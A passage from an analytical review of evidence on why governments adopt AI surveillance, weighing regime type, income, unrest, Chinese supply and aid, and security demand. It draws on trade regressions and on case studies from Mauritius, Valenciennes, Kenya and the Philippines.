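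Ratios give a different result. In the illustrative table, autocracies and weak democracies are about 10% less likely than mature democracies to have a link in the other frontier technologies and 20% less likely in surveillance AI. The exact figures depend on the invented baseline, but any baseline that keeps AI links as rare as they are gives the same pattern. The economists checked several of their other results by using the number of deals instead of links, but published no such check for this regression.

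Two further problems could hide a real lead for autocracies. The first version of the calculation controls for the size of a country's economy but not for its average income, so a poor country with a large population is treated the same as a rich country with a small population and an economy of the same size. If income per person matters, some autocracies may be buying a lot for their means. Secrecy could also keep their purchases out of the record. The economists reply that companies do publicise sales to such governments, including American sales to Kuwait and Chinese sales to Saudi Arabia. They also repeated the regression without American sellers, who might be the most embarrassed by such customers, and the interaction was again 3.3 points, but this check does not address secrecy by buyers.

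The general claim about importers was also added later. In 2023, Beraja and colleagues claimed only that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import this technology from China, and the evidence for that narrower claim is better.

### Chinese and American sales

The economists then ran the same equation for one seller at a time to test whether its surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. The table shows the results for China and the United States, with all sellers together for comparison.

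| Seller | Gap in other frontier technologies | Extra term for surveillance AI (standard error) | Net gap in surveillance AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sellers | −3.8 | +3.3 (0.7) | −0.5 |
| China | −0.4 | +22.2 (10.3) | +21.8 |
| China, deals up to 2017 | −0.4 | +16.6 (9.9) | +16.2 |
| United States | −0.3 | −1.5 (7.7) | −1.8 |
| United States, deals up to 2017 | −0.3 | −23.0 (10.4) | −23.3 |

For China, the net gap is nearly as large as the extra term, because China sells other frontier goods to the two groups almost equally. It probably sells them to practically every country. If so, the estimates imply that China has sold surveillance AI to about 40% of mature democracies and 62% of autocracies and weak democracies with similar economies. Among 100 such countries, with the same mix of regimes as the sample, guessing that every country bought from China would be right about 51 times, and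 guessing that only the autocracies and weak democracies did would be right about 61 times. Regime type therefore helps predict who buys from China, but many guesses would still be wrong.

The estimate is just over twice its standard error, so the data are consistent with a lean of anywhere from 2 to 42 points. When the economists controlled for legal systems and religion, the lean stayed at 22 points but the standard error rose to 12, so the estimate was no longer statistically significant by the usual threshold. The lean also remained when they controlled for Chinese aid. The estimate for the United States is indistinguishable from zero. In a regression that pools the two sellers, China's lean exceeds the American one by 32 points with a standard error of 10, so the difference between the sellers is more certain than the size of either lean.

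The two rows for deals up to 2017 test another explanation, that American companies stopped serving autocracies and left the market to China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, three (Microsoft, IBM and Google) have announced limits on such sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. But American sales already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points before these announcements, and the lean disappears when the later years are included. American companies found more new customers among autocracies and weak democracies after 2017 than before. The figure for the early period is rough because it uses less than half of the deals.

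Simple shares of deals show less of a lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. In the July 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues reported that these countries accounted for 44% of China's deals and 24% of American deals. The averages in the 2025 version imply about 60% and 27%, and the change in China's share is too large to be rounding. These countries make up 52 of the 100 in the sample, so China's customers are either a fairly even mix or moderately tilted towards them. The 22-point lean emerges because mature democracies have larger economies and would be expected to buy more.

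Autocracies and weak democracies don't depend on China either. On the averages above, Chinese companies account for 26% of their deals, compared with 9% for mature democracies. Most of their other deals are with companies from neither China nor the United States. In smart city deals, for example, Germany is the second-largest exporter, with 124 deals to China's 158. China's deals can lean heavily towards autocracies while the gap for all sellers is close to zero, because China is only one of more than thirty sellers and the regression weights them all equally.

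China's dominance as an exporter also has little to do with its customers' politics. Relative to other sellers and other frontier goods, China is 47 percentage points more likely to have a link in surveillance AI with any given country. The figure is only slightly higher, at 52 points, among autocracies and weak democracies alone. Both estimates have a standard error of 3 points.

### Is it regime type or income?

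A country with a low Polity score usually differs from a mature democracy in many other ways, and any of them could explain why it buys from China. The economists replaced regime type with 167 other characteristics, one at a time, and estimated how much China's sales leaned towards countries above the median on each. Only three characteristics had a larger positive lean than the 22 points for a low Polity score: energy production (29 points), the size of the labour force (24) and the number of votes cast in legislative elections (23).

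The economists see this as a sign of how much political institutions matter, but the same list suggests the pattern could instead reflect income and population. China's sales lean towards countries with large populations by 21 or 22 points, towards countries where a large share of people work in agriculture by 21, and away from countries with high national income per person by 24. The autocracies and weak democracies that buy surveillance AI from China are often also populous countries with low average incomes, so testing one characteristic at a time cannot separate the effect of politics from the effects of income and population. A regression with both regime type and income per person would be a better test, but the economists do not report one.

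The income explanation fits Ünver and Ertan's finding that Chinese exports of advanced technology clustered in poorer countries. If low income is what makes Chinese prices attractive, regime type could still help predict which countries buy from China, but it would add little to a prediction that already accounted for income.

The list also bears on Feldstein's preferred predictor, military spending. China's sales lean 10 points towards countries with above-median military spending in dollars, but 6 points away from those that spend an above-median share of their national income on the military. The economists give no standard errors, but this pattern is what one would expect if total military spending predicts purchases mainly because it reflects a country's size.

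### Purchases in years of unrest

Income, population and regime type change slowly, so they cannot explain why a government buys in one year and not another. The economists therefore asked whether autocracies and weak democracies buy from China when they face political unrest. If they do, the purchases look more like an attempt to keep control than an ordinary upgrade of police equipment.

The paper measures unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. The paper counts 18.4 million events of twelve types, including protests, violence and threats, but also investigations, demands and expressions of disapproval. One sample headline reports that police in Laos arrested eight activists who were planning protests, so the count includes a government's own acts of repression.

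The regression covers 1,226 country-years and estimates the chance that a country bought surveillance AI from China in a given year. It includes unrest in that year and the years around it, with fixed effects for each country and for each year, the latter to allow for worldwide trends. In the simplest version, one standard deviation more unrest in a year is associated with a 7.3-percentage-point higher chance of buying from China (standard error 4.1). After controls for each country's own trend, total trade and GDP, the figure is 9.7 points (standard error 4.8).

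That would be a large effect. Autocracies and weak democracies in the sample made an average of 2.2 deals with China over 14 years, so on average they made a deal in at most about 16% of years. An increase of 7 to 10 percentage points would raise that chance by roughly half. But a one-standard-deviation change in unrest may be larger than most countries experience from one year to the next, since a few heavily reported countries account for much of the variation.

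The estimates are only 1.8 to 2.0 times their standard errors. Taken at face value, the 9.7-point figure is consistent with a true effect anywhere from zero to 19 points. The estimates for smart city deals are smaller, from 4.0 to 5.6 points, and equally borderline. Counting deals instead of links gives a clearer result, 2.6 times its standard error with full controls, but drops more than a quarter of the country-years. Restricting the data to deals from Feldstein's sources hardly changes the result, but this is little reassurance because most of the Chinese deals are probably the same in both sets.

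### Does unrest cause the purchases?

The economists interpret the result as causal for several reasons. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, so the governments do not seem to have been about to buy anyway. The pattern does not appear in mature democracies, where the estimates are negative, between −5.5 and −7.4 points with standard errors of about 5. It also does not appear in China's sales of other frontier technologies, so it does not simply reflect a general increase in trade with China. Their earlier research inside China found that local unrest led police to buy more facial recognition, which makes it plausible that unrest motivates governments to buy.

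The comparison with mature democracies is the best of these arguments. The two groups differ by 13 to 17 points, and treating them as separate samples gives a standard error of 6 or 7. This evidence is at least as strong as the result for autocracies and weak democracies alone. A third factor that raised both unrest and purchases could explain the difference only if it did so in one group of countries and not the other.

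The lack of an earlier trend is much weaker evidence. The economists use the year before the unrest as their baseline, which leaves only one earlier year to compare with it, and one comparison can't show much of a trend. Purchases two years before the unrest were about 2 points lower than in the baseline year, with a standard error of 2. In the January 2023 version, the economists estimated the year before the unrest separately and got −6.8 points with a standard error of 15 or, with a control for GDP, −31 points with a standard error of 33. Those estimates are compatible with almost any trend.

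Yearly data also cannot show whether unrest or a purchase came first within a year. A government that signed a contract in March after protests in January looks the same as one that signed in January and provoked protests in March. A police command centre can take a long time to negotiate, so a purchase in the same year as the unrest that prompted it would be somewhat surprising. An election could cause both protests and new security spending. The count of unrest includes arrests and coercion by the authorities, so a planned crackdown could both raise the count and lead to a purchase.

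News coverage could also link unrest to the deals, because the data on unrest and on many of the deals come from published reports. A country that attracts more foreign journalists in a given year may therefore appear to have more of both. The comparison with turbines and other frontier goods cannot rule this out, because customs data on those goods do not depend on journalists. Mature democracies show no such pattern, which is evidence against this explanation unless news coverage of those countries is steadier.

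The data are also too thin to show that the response is specific to surveillance AI or to China. The estimates for other frontier technologies are between 2 and 6 points, with standard errors of 6 or 7, so they are statistically compatible with the 7 to 10 points found for surveillance AI. The estimates for American sales of surveillance AI in years of unrest are larger than those for Chinese sales, at 0.11 to 0.24, but their standard errors are about 0.14. The economists report no difference in American sales in those years and acknowledge that they have too little data to test other exporters. Governments facing unrest may turn to whichever supplier is available.

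The economists found that imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, but Chinese investment and construction did not. They take this as evidence of a concerted effort to strengthen the state's power to coerce. The pattern fits just as well with a government that had already decided to tighten political control and then bought cameras, bought weapons and arrested opponents. The economists accept a similar explanation for the decline in electoral institutions that accompanied purchases in years of unrest, treating both as results of a move towards greater political control. If the unrest is also a result of that move, it would still help to predict when an autocracy or weak democracy will buy from China, but calming the protests would not necessarily stop the purchase.

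## The case that suppliers decide who adopts

The supply explanation starts with the vendor, whereas the explanations so far start with a government that wants AI surveillance and looks for a vendor. A company offers a complete system, often with a cheap loan and occasionally for free, and the government accepts something it might never have looked for. If most purchases happened this way, the best predictor of adoption would be which companies sell in a country and on what terms.

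Suppliers might bring the tools to governments that would not otherwise buy them, or they might only influence when a government buys, how much and from whom. Only the first effect would add countries to a yes-or-no list such as the AIGS Index. To tell the two apart, we need some idea of what each government would have done without a supplier's offer.

### What the suppliers offer

Most of the evidence concerns Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) reports that Huawei's equipment can cost 30% less than its competitors', and attributes this partly to Chinese government subsidies and cheap loans from the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China.

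It is harder to say whether Chinese surveillance AI is equally cheap. Beraja and colleagues know the value of only about 5% of the deals they studied. Among those, the median contract was worth $22.5 million for Chinese companies and $21.5 million for companies from other countries. Contract values depend on how much each customer ordered, so Chinese companies could still have charged less per camera.

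Chinese companies also benefited from police contracts at home. In earlier research, Beraja and colleagues found that these contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street camera footage, which they used to train their software. The companies developed more new products and became more likely to export. Chinese police had in effect paid part of the development cost, and the companies could then offer foreign governments a product that already worked.

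Huawei sells its safe city platform as a single package. In *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven*, Huawei calls itself the only vendor able to integrate police command, surveillance, transport and cloud computing. It also sends engineers to help some customers run the equipment, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Loans make up for a lack of money, and a ready-made system with visiting engineers makes up for a lack of expertise, so a country's wealth and state capacity should predict adoption less well where vendors provide both.

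Huawei probably exaggerates how far its systems have spread. It claims to have installed them in 230 cities in more than 90 countries. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found 73 agreements in 52 countries in public sources in English and Chinese up to September 2019. Secret contracts may explain some of the gap, but Huawei's other claims give reason for caution. It claimed that crime in the Kenyan areas covered by its system fell by 46% in 2015, but Kenyan police figures show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. A government that believes Huawei's figures may buy a system it does not need.

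### A loan in Mauritius

Mauritius, a small island state, has a reputation as one of Africa's best democracies. In 2015 Huawei sent its government an unsolicited bid for a safe city system, according to *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project* by AidData, a research group that tracks projects financed by the Chinese state. The plan included 4,000 "smart" cameras along roads and walkways, a command centre and new police radios.

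Huawei signed its contract in December 2017. The following April, China Eximbank lent Mauritius Telecom, a partly state-owned company, $73.7 million towards the cost. The government guaranteed the loan, which has a fixed interest rate of 2% and runs for 20 years, with no repayments in the first seven. The police lease the system from Mauritius Telecom for 20 years at a total of $465.3 million before tax, made up of $410 million for the cameras and command centre, $46 million for the radios and $9.3 million for steel poles.

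The value of the subsidy depends on what the loan would have cost elsewhere. AidData estimates that 56% of it is in effect a gift:

0.56 × $73.7 million ≈ $41 million

Assuming that an ordinary lender would have charged 10% a year gives roughly this estimate. At 5%, the gift would be about 29% of the loan, or $21 million. The police's payments are spread over 20 years, so they are also worth less in today's money. After adjusting for that, the gift covers about 7% of the bill at 5% interest and about 21% at 10%. Mauritius agreed to pay for most of the system itself, which suggests that the government wanted it.

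Spreading the payments may have mattered more than the discount. The police paid $13 million up front and then owed just under $20 million a year for the first seven years, so the government would pay only about a quarter of the total in its first five years. A politician who expects an election within that time has reason to like these terms, even if the system is expensive in the long run.

The loan is often described as tied to Chinese contractors, but the evidence for a formal condition is indirect. The loan agreement is secret, and Kasenally, in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project*, reasons that such a condition would be consistent with Chinese practice. A formal condition would have changed little, because the loan helped pay for a contract that Huawei had already signed. The government had also avoided competitive bidding by using a national security exemption in its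 procurement law. The police refused to give the National Audit Office the lease agreements, citing confidentiality clauses.

Kasenally found good reasons to think Huawei created some of the demand. Before the bid, officials had discussed only upgrading the police's existing cameras. Several people she interviewed struggled to explain why an island with little serious crime needed a safe city. But the Chinese companies CITCC and Dahua had already installed 340 cameras in the Port Louis and Grand Baie areas with interest-free Chinese loans, according to AidData. Without Huawei's bid, Mauritius would probably still have bought some newer cameras, though perhaps later, in smaller numbers and from a different company.

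Politics may also explain why the bid succeeded. In 2015 Mauritius was in a legal dispute with Britain over the Chagos Islands, which soured its relations with Britain and the United States, and Kasenally suggests that this made it an ideal time to move closer to China. The ruling party had long-standing ties with the Chinese Communist Party. Kasenally also notes that the country's democratic decline accelerated from 2017, as the project got under way. A company can make the same offer to many governments, and each government's politics may help determine whether it accepts.

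The system has outlasted the government that bought it, which lost the 2024 election. In July 2026, according to Le Defi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle*, the new government was considering whether to add AI to detect some traffic offences. CSIS warned that high replacement costs could lock in customers who adopted Huawei's equipment. If so, an offer that one government accepts can shape what its successors buy, whatever their politics.

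### A gift in Valenciennes

In 2017, Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a surveillance system that included 240 cameras worth €2 million. *Huawei in Valenciennes*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes how the group obtained the contract through a freedom of information request. According to the contract, Huawei wanted to adapt its system to the technical and administrative constraints of French local authorities so that it could sell the system across France.

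The cameras could perform facial recognition, which French law does not generally allow, and the town promised not to use it. It invited an independent expert and a representative of the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, to confirm that the feature was off. The software could still detect loitering, intrusions and abandoned objects. A town would have little reason to pay for facial recognition that it could not legally use, so the supplier is almost certainly the reason the system included it.

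The town's interest in video surveillance did not depend on Huawei, however. The CNIL warned Valenciennes that its use of the cameras was disproportionate because they filmed private spaces and captured number plates, which a municipality may not do. Soon afterwards, Huawei ended the partnership as part of its decision to leave the European market, and the cameras lost their technical support. In 2025 a public tender in Valenciennes sought equipment to display the feeds of "existing and future" cameras (BOAMP, France's bulletin of public contracts, 2025). The notice concerns screens rather than AI, so it shows lasting demand for cameras but not for the analytics that Huawei had included for free.

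The gift also did not change France's place in the AIGS Index, because Marseille's predictive policing project would have been enough for a "yes". A donated system will rarely be the only one in a large country with many cities, so gifts can change national adoption figures mainly in small countries or those that have hardly started buying.

Huawei is not the only company to use this approach. Privacy International compares it with IBM's Smarter Cities Challenge, through which the American company gave selected cities smart city infrastructure for free. Uganda's experience suggests what a company might hope to gain. In 2015 President Yoweri Museveni formally received a safe city platform from the Chinese ambassador, with 20 cameras at 10 locations in Kampala. Carter and Carter put the value of the equipment promised to the city at a little under $1.2 million. In 2019 Uganda's security forces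 signed a contract with Huawei for a $126 million facial recognition system. Cameroon's network also started small, with 70 Huawei cameras in 2014. It grew in phases, helped by government borrowing, and the government reportedly hopes for 24,000 cameras, according to the China Global South Project.

We would expect these sequences if small projects lead to large sales, but also if a government wanted a large system from the beginning and started with a trial. Towns and countries where a small project led to nothing attract less attention, so we cannot tell from the successes how often small projects lead to large sales.

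### Who signs with Huawei

Data on many customers give a better idea of whom suppliers reach. Of the 73 agreements that CSIS found, 71% were in countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free or Not Free on average between 2009 and 2018. By comparison, 56% of all countries had one of those ratings in 2018 (59 Partly Free and 50 Not Free, out of 195).

| Freedom House rating | Share of Huawei's safe city agreements | Share of all countries |
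|---|---|---|
| Free | 29% | 44% |
| Partly Free | 44% | 30% |
| Not Free | 27% | 26% |

Not Free countries signed about as many agreements as we would expect from their number. Partly Free countries signed more than expected, and the 14-point excess is a little over twice its standard error. The excess is less certain than this suggests, because some countries signed several agreements. Swing states similarly lead in Feldstein's 2022 data, which is unsurprising because CSIS used his index as one of its sources.

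CSIS concluded that a country's income seemed to predict adoption of Huawei's safe city equipment about as strongly as its freedom rating. Lower-middle-income countries signed 42% of the agreements it counted, although they make up little more than a fifth of the World Bank's list of economies. Upper-middle-income countries signed another 29%. CSIS did not report an analysis that combined the two factors, so Partly Free countries might be overrepresented because many of them have middling incomes. Its count also includes memoranda of understanding and agreements with private companies, some of which would not count as adoption by a public authority.

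Carter and Carter did include income and regime type in the same calculation. They used AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Communications projects account for 90% of the value. Some of these include surveillance equipment, but many are ordinary telephone and internet infrastructure, so the study is mostly about telecommunications rather than AI. The projects vary widely in size. The median transfer is worth $1.2 million, while Indonesia received $391 million, including a $300 million credit to its state-owned telephone company in 2009.

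Democracies received about 55% of the total value and autocracies 45%, but democracies lead only because of Indonesia, which counted as a democracy when it received the money. Without Indonesia, autocracies received nearly 70%. That share is uncertain, because subtracting Indonesia's $391 million from the full $1.6 billion leaves autocracies with about 60% of the remainder, while the 70% figure fits a total of about $1.1 billion. Autocracies received the larger share in either case. Uzbekistan, Cameroon and Chad were among the largest recipients, though Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, came fourth.

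Carter and Carter then estimated the following equation for each country and year:

log of Huawei commitments = baseline for that year + effects of population, GDP per person, Chinese aid, democracy and other country characteristics + error

Carter and Carter found a link between autocracy and Huawei transfers when they looked at regime type alone, but it did not hold once they controlled for other country characteristics. They used the logarithm of the transfers' value so that Indonesia would not dominate the results. Huawei committed more to countries with larger populations, lower incomes and more Chinese aid. Two other controls, natural resources and recent coup attempts, made no detectable difference.

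The link with income supports the supply explanation, because a low price and a cheap loan should matter most to poorer countries. But Carter and Carter interpret the link with population and income as a sign of demand, because big countries are attractive markets and poor ones look for bargains. We would expect the same estimate whether Huawei sought out populous, poor countries or those countries sought out Huawei. The estimate does count against the idea that Huawei chooses its customers because they are autocracies.

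The result shouldn't be applied directly to facial recognition. Almost every government wants a telephone network, but governments differ more in how much they want software that identifies people in a crowd. Carter and Carter make this contrast, citing Beraja and colleagues' results for Chinese facial recognition. Regime type could therefore help predict who buys surveillance AI from China even if it is irrelevant to most of Huawei's business.

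### Whether Chinese aid leads to purchases

If suppliers decide who adopts, countries that receive more money from a supplier's government should buy more surveillance technology from that supplier. The two studies that tested this for China reached different results. Carter and Carter found that countries with more Chinese aid received more technology from Huawei. Beraja and colleagues found no link between Chinese aid and imports of Chinese surveillance AI.

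Autocracies and weak democracies may have bought Chinese AI because they received more Chinese aid and the AI worked with infrastructure that China had already financed. Beraja and colleagues tested this explanation by adding total Chinese aid to their regression and letting its effect differ between surveillance AI and other frontier technologies. One standard deviation more aid raised the chance of a trade link in surveillance AI, relative to other frontier technologies, by only 0.4 percentage points. They got similar results when they looked separately at official development assistance, other official flows and direct financing.

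The standard error of that estimate is 4.9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 9-point fall to a 10-point rise. A 10-point rise would be nearly half the size of China's estimated lean towards autocracies and weak democracies. That lean hardly changed when the economists controlled for aid, which is good evidence that aid does not explain it. But because the range is so wide, the study provides much weaker evidence that aid has no effect on purchases.

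The test also covers only the 100 largest economies. Smaller economies account for just 148 of the 1,636 deals in the full record, but they include Mauritius, and a loan of a given size matters more to a small economy than to a large one. Any effect of Chinese finance on whether a country adopts at all would be easiest to find among the countries the test leaves out.

Carter and Carter's positive result has the opposite weakness. Their Huawei projects come from AidData, which records projects that involve Chinese government bodies or state-owned entities. It could easily miss a Huawei system that a city bought with its own money, so it is more likely to include Huawei sales in places where the Chinese state was already lending. If the measure of Chinese aid also counted the loans that paid for Huawei's projects, the link would be partly circular, because a loan like the one to Mauritius would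 be included in both the aid measure and the Huawei data.

Even if aid and purchases are linked, there are two possible explanations. Chinese loans might persuade governments to buy, or governments with close ties to Beijing might be more likely both to borrow from China and to choose its companies. Kasenally's account of Mauritius fits either explanation. The distinction matters less for prediction. A country that already receives a lot of Chinese aid appears more likely to get a Huawei project than one that does not, but there is little evidence that this extends to AI surveillance.

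Controlling for aid could still hide an effect of regime type if China lent more to autocracies because they were autocracies. Carter and Carter cite research that found that Chinese development finance did not systematically favor autocracies, which makes this less likely.

### Several sellers for one buyer

The supply explanation is weakest where a buyer can choose between many suppliers. Feldstein reported in 2019 that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build safe cities, the British arms manufacturer BAE had sold it mass surveillance systems and the Japanese company NEC was selling facial recognition cameras there. Saudi Arabia has little need for a subsidised loan, and if any one of these companies had withdrawn, the others could still have sold to it.

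The trade record includes many other exporters. In 2020, for instance, an Israeli company sold digital investigation tools to Brazil's federal police. *Sources of AI innovation* argues that focusing on the rivalry between the United States and China gives an incomplete picture of how and why countries acquire AI, because many other countries also influence it.

Suppliers could nevertheless differ in whom they sell to, and researchers disagree about how. The findings of Beraja and colleagues and those of Unver and Ertan are almost exactly opposite:

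| | China's customers | American companies' customers |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and colleagues, surveillance AI | Lean towards autocracies and weak democracies | No clear lean by regime type |
| Unver and Ertan, AI products in general | Regime type does not explain exports | Regime type helps to explain exports |

China has a broad range of customers in Unver and Ertan's data, similar to what Carter and Carter found for Huawei. A supplier that sells to almost anyone, at prices poorer countries can afford, would weaken the link between regime type and adoption, because governments that American companies neglect could buy from it.

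Studies disagree on which seller reaches more countries. Unver and Ertan found that more countries import surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China, although China sells AI in general to more countries. Beraja and colleagues recorded surveillance AI sales from China to 83 of the 100 largest economies and from the United States to 57. The two teams must be counting different products or deals. Until someone reconciles their lists, researchers can't safely draw conclusions about who buys from each country, much less about what buyers want.

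Beraja and colleagues also provide some evidence for their conclusion that governments seeking tighter political control can turn to different exporters, even if they mostly turn to China. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more surveillance AI from the United States in years of high unrest saw their electoral institutions decline by about as much as those that imported more from China. The estimate for imports from the United States is less certain, at just under twice its standard error in the simplest version of the analysis.

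Supply may matter more in Africa, where fewer governments can pay from their own budgets. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* reports on a survey of governments that use Chinese technology and credit lines to monitor public spaces, including in Nairobi, Lusaka and Abuja. Nigeria is the largest African market for Chinese surveillance equipment, and V-Dem classifies it as only just a democracy. It is also Africa's most populous country, so the size of its market fits Carter and Carter's finding about population at least as well as any explanation based on regime type.

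### When sellers refuse

Suppliers can also prevent adoption by refusing to sell. According to Beraja and colleagues, the three American companies that have announced limits follow different rules. IBM restricts sales by the customer's regime type, Microsoft does not sell to police departments, and Google does not sell to governments at all.

A rule like Microsoft's or Google's applies to democracies and dictatorships alike, so it should not change the difference in adoption between them. A rule like the one the economists attribute to IBM would make autocracies less likely to be among a company's customers, even if they wanted the tools as much as democracies did. If many companies adopted such a rule, regime type would help predict adoption because of sellers' choices, and a researcher who looked only at purchases could easily mistake this for a difference in demand.

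So far the refusals have probably been too few to have much effect, since American sales did not shift further towards mature democracies after the announcements. American companies also account for only 13% of the deals on record, so even if they had all refused every customer, most of the sales could have gone ahead.

A refusal should matter more after a government has bought a system, because it may then depend on one company for repairs and updates. Huawei withdrew from Valenciennes for business reasons, not ethical ones, but its withdrawal left the town with cameras that nobody would maintain. A government that has not yet signed a contract can approach another vendor, but one with a command centre built around a single company's software would have to replace much of what it already owns.

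## The case that crime, terrorism and public order drive adoption

According to the demand explanation, governments usually adopt these tools because of a security problem, such as violent crime, a terrorist attack, a large public event or an emergency. Huawei can send any government an unsolicited bid, but an official still has to decide that the country needs the system. Mayors and governors can lose their posts if robberies become too common, whether they were elected or appointed by a ruling party. If the explanation is right, regime type should do little to improve a prediction of adoption that already accounts for the threats a country faces.

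Greitens (2020) makes the best-known version of this argument in *Dealing with Demand for China’s Global Surveillance Exports*. She distinguishes "push" factors, such as China's foreign policy, from "pull" factors in the buying countries, and concludes that both matter. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said they bought the systems to control crime and attract investment. Mayors, provincial governors or heads of public safety often make the initial decision, and some need results before the next election. Greitens thinks this may favour China's closed, ready-made systems, which can be started up quickly. If so, elections could make some governments keener to buy.

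An official's stated reason for adopting a surveillance tool is weak evidence of the real one, partly because vendors suggest reasons. Greitens notes that Huawei tailors its marketing to the region, stressing extremist threats in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data handling and environmental protection in Europe. A mayor who repeats the sales pitch will name a plausible local problem, whatever the actual motive.

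### Greitens's dataset

Greitens led a team that searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese. They found Chinese surveillance and public security platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, with most adoptions in the last few years of that period. They counted only full platforms with a command centre, so they excluded cities that had only bought cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision.

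Greitens reports that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt a Chinese platform. She found relatively little correlation between adoption and a country's level of democracy. Safe city projects existed in free countries such as France and Germany, in countries in between such as Uganda and Pakistan, and in authoritarian countries such as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

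She published very little of the evidence behind these findings. Her report contains a map and a chart of the cumulative number of adopting countries, but no regression table, standard errors or definition of high crime or strategic importance. She writes in one endnote that a "systematic quantitative exploration of these associations" is available from her, as part of an unfinished book, and in another she offers more detail about the dataset on the same terms.

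This leaves readers unable to check some alternative explanations. Many of the countries with the highest murder rates are middle-income countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and CSIS found that middle-income countries signed most of Huawei's safe city agreements. A link between crime and adoption might therefore reflect income. The choice of crime measure also matters, because police in well-run states record a larger share of crimes. If "strategic importance" included Chinese lending, part of that finding would be circular, since Chinese loans pay for some of the platforms.

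It is also unclear how much knowing a country's crime level helps predict adoption. Suppose that 80 of 180 countries have a Chinese platform, including 47 of the 90 countries with the most crime and 33 of the other 90. The gap is 16 percentage points, about twice its standard error. Guessing "yes" for the high-crime countries and "no" for the rest would be right 104 times, only four more than guessing "no" for every country. The actual gap in Greitens's data may be much larger, but a gap of this size would also fit her statement that high-crime countries are "comparatively more likely" to adopt.

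Her finding of a weak correlation with democracy agrees with Feldstein's, but it concerns only Chinese platforms. A city that bought its command centre from an American company would not appear in her data.

### Four cases

The table gives dates for four governments that cited security. These can help show whether the threat came before the purchase, which correlations between countries do not show.

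| Country | Threat | Decision | Deployment | In office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Westgate attack, September 2013 | First tender February 2012; second award May 2014; contract November 2014 | Late 2014 at the earliest | Mwai Kibaki's coalition in 2012; Uhuru Kenyatta's Jubilee coalition in 2014 |
| Philippines | Crime in general | Contract November 2018; loan June 2021 | None; officials halted the project in May 2022 | Rodrigo Duterte (PDP–Laban) |
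| France | Olympic Games, July 2024 | Law of May 2023 | Trials from spring 2024 | Emmanuel Macron's centrists |
| Sweden | Gang shootings, with a record number of deaths in 2022 | Proposal for live facial recognition, after the 2022 election | Regulator cleared police to search stored photographs in 2019 | Social Democrats in 2019; Ulf Kristersson's centre-right coalition from October 2022 |

### Kenya before and after Westgate

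On 21 September 2013, gunmen from the Somali group al-Shabaab attacked the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi and killed 67 people. Fourteen months later, the government signed a contract with Safaricom, the country's largest mobile phone company, for a police communication and surveillance system in Nairobi and Mombasa. Fin24's *Safaricom seals security deal with Kenya's govt* (2014) reported a price of 14.9 billion shillings, or $165 million, and said a parliamentary committee had cited Westgate when it approved the project. Based on these dates alone, Kenya looks like a clear example of a security shock leading to a purchase.

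However, the government had started trying to buy such a system well before the attack. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Judicial Review Case No. 441 of 2013*, in February 2012 it invited companies to apply to supply a national police surveillance and command system. Only Chinese companies could apply, because a Chinese government loan was to cover the cost. ZTE scored 76.7 out of 80 in the technical evaluation and Huawei scored 61.76. Huawei complained to the procurement review board, which dismissed its case in January 2013.

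Nation's *China firms fight over security system tender* reported that the head of the civil service had already written that the government could not afford the project, because it also had to pay for a general election, rising wages and the transfer of powers to local government. On 3 October 2013, twelve days after the Westgate attack began, the interior ministry's tender committee rejected the financial proposal from ZTE, the only bidder left, and the ministry ended the procurement later that month. The timing suggests that a security shock is not enough by itself to make a government buy.

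The attack may have sped up the next attempt. On 24 March 2014 the police asked to skip competitive bidding and buy directly from one company. They got permission the next day, and the ministry awarded Safaricom the contract on 8 May, about six weeks after the request, according to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014). The ministry was in a hurry because security was deteriorating and its earlier tenders had failed. It also wanted to replace a police radio system that was three decades old.

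Officials had a legal reason to emphasise security. Kenyan law allowed direct procurement if the need was urgent, other methods were therefore impractical, and the circumstances were neither foreseeable nor caused by the buyer's own delays. The committee accepted that the scale of the insecurity had been unforeseeable, although the government had been seeking a similar system since 2012 and a new police radio network since 2002. The committee also cited the attacks around Mpeketoni, on the coast, but these took place in mid-June 2014, more than five weeks after the award, so they cannot have prompted it.

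The payment terms had also changed. Safaricom agreed to wait a year for its first payment and to spread the rest over several years. It also accepted radio spectrum worth 6.75 billion shillings, which it wanted for its 4G network, as part of the price. The government could not afford the system in 2013 and may have bought it in 2014 because of Westgate, these terms or both.

The change of government in 2013 made little difference to Kenya's demand for CCTV. Kibaki's administration opened the first tender and Kenyatta's signed the eventual contract. The opposition called for the Safaricom award to be cancelled, and critics objected to the lack of open bidding. Huawei supplied the equipment, as The Standard reported in *Safaricom reveals Huawei involvement in CCTV tender*, despite having lost to ZTE two years earlier.

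### The Safe Philippines project

The Philippine surveillance plan grew out of a crime-fighting campaign that predated Duterte's presidency, according to BRI Monitor (2022), a group that tracks China's Belt and Road projects. No single shock prompted it. After Duterte took office in 2016, the national government became interested in using the technology nationwide, including live facial recognition. Officials submitted a feasibility study that December, and the interior department signed a contract with the Chinese company CITCC in November 2018, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping. The plan included 12,000 cameras for Metro Manila and Davao, a national command centre and equipment from Huawei.

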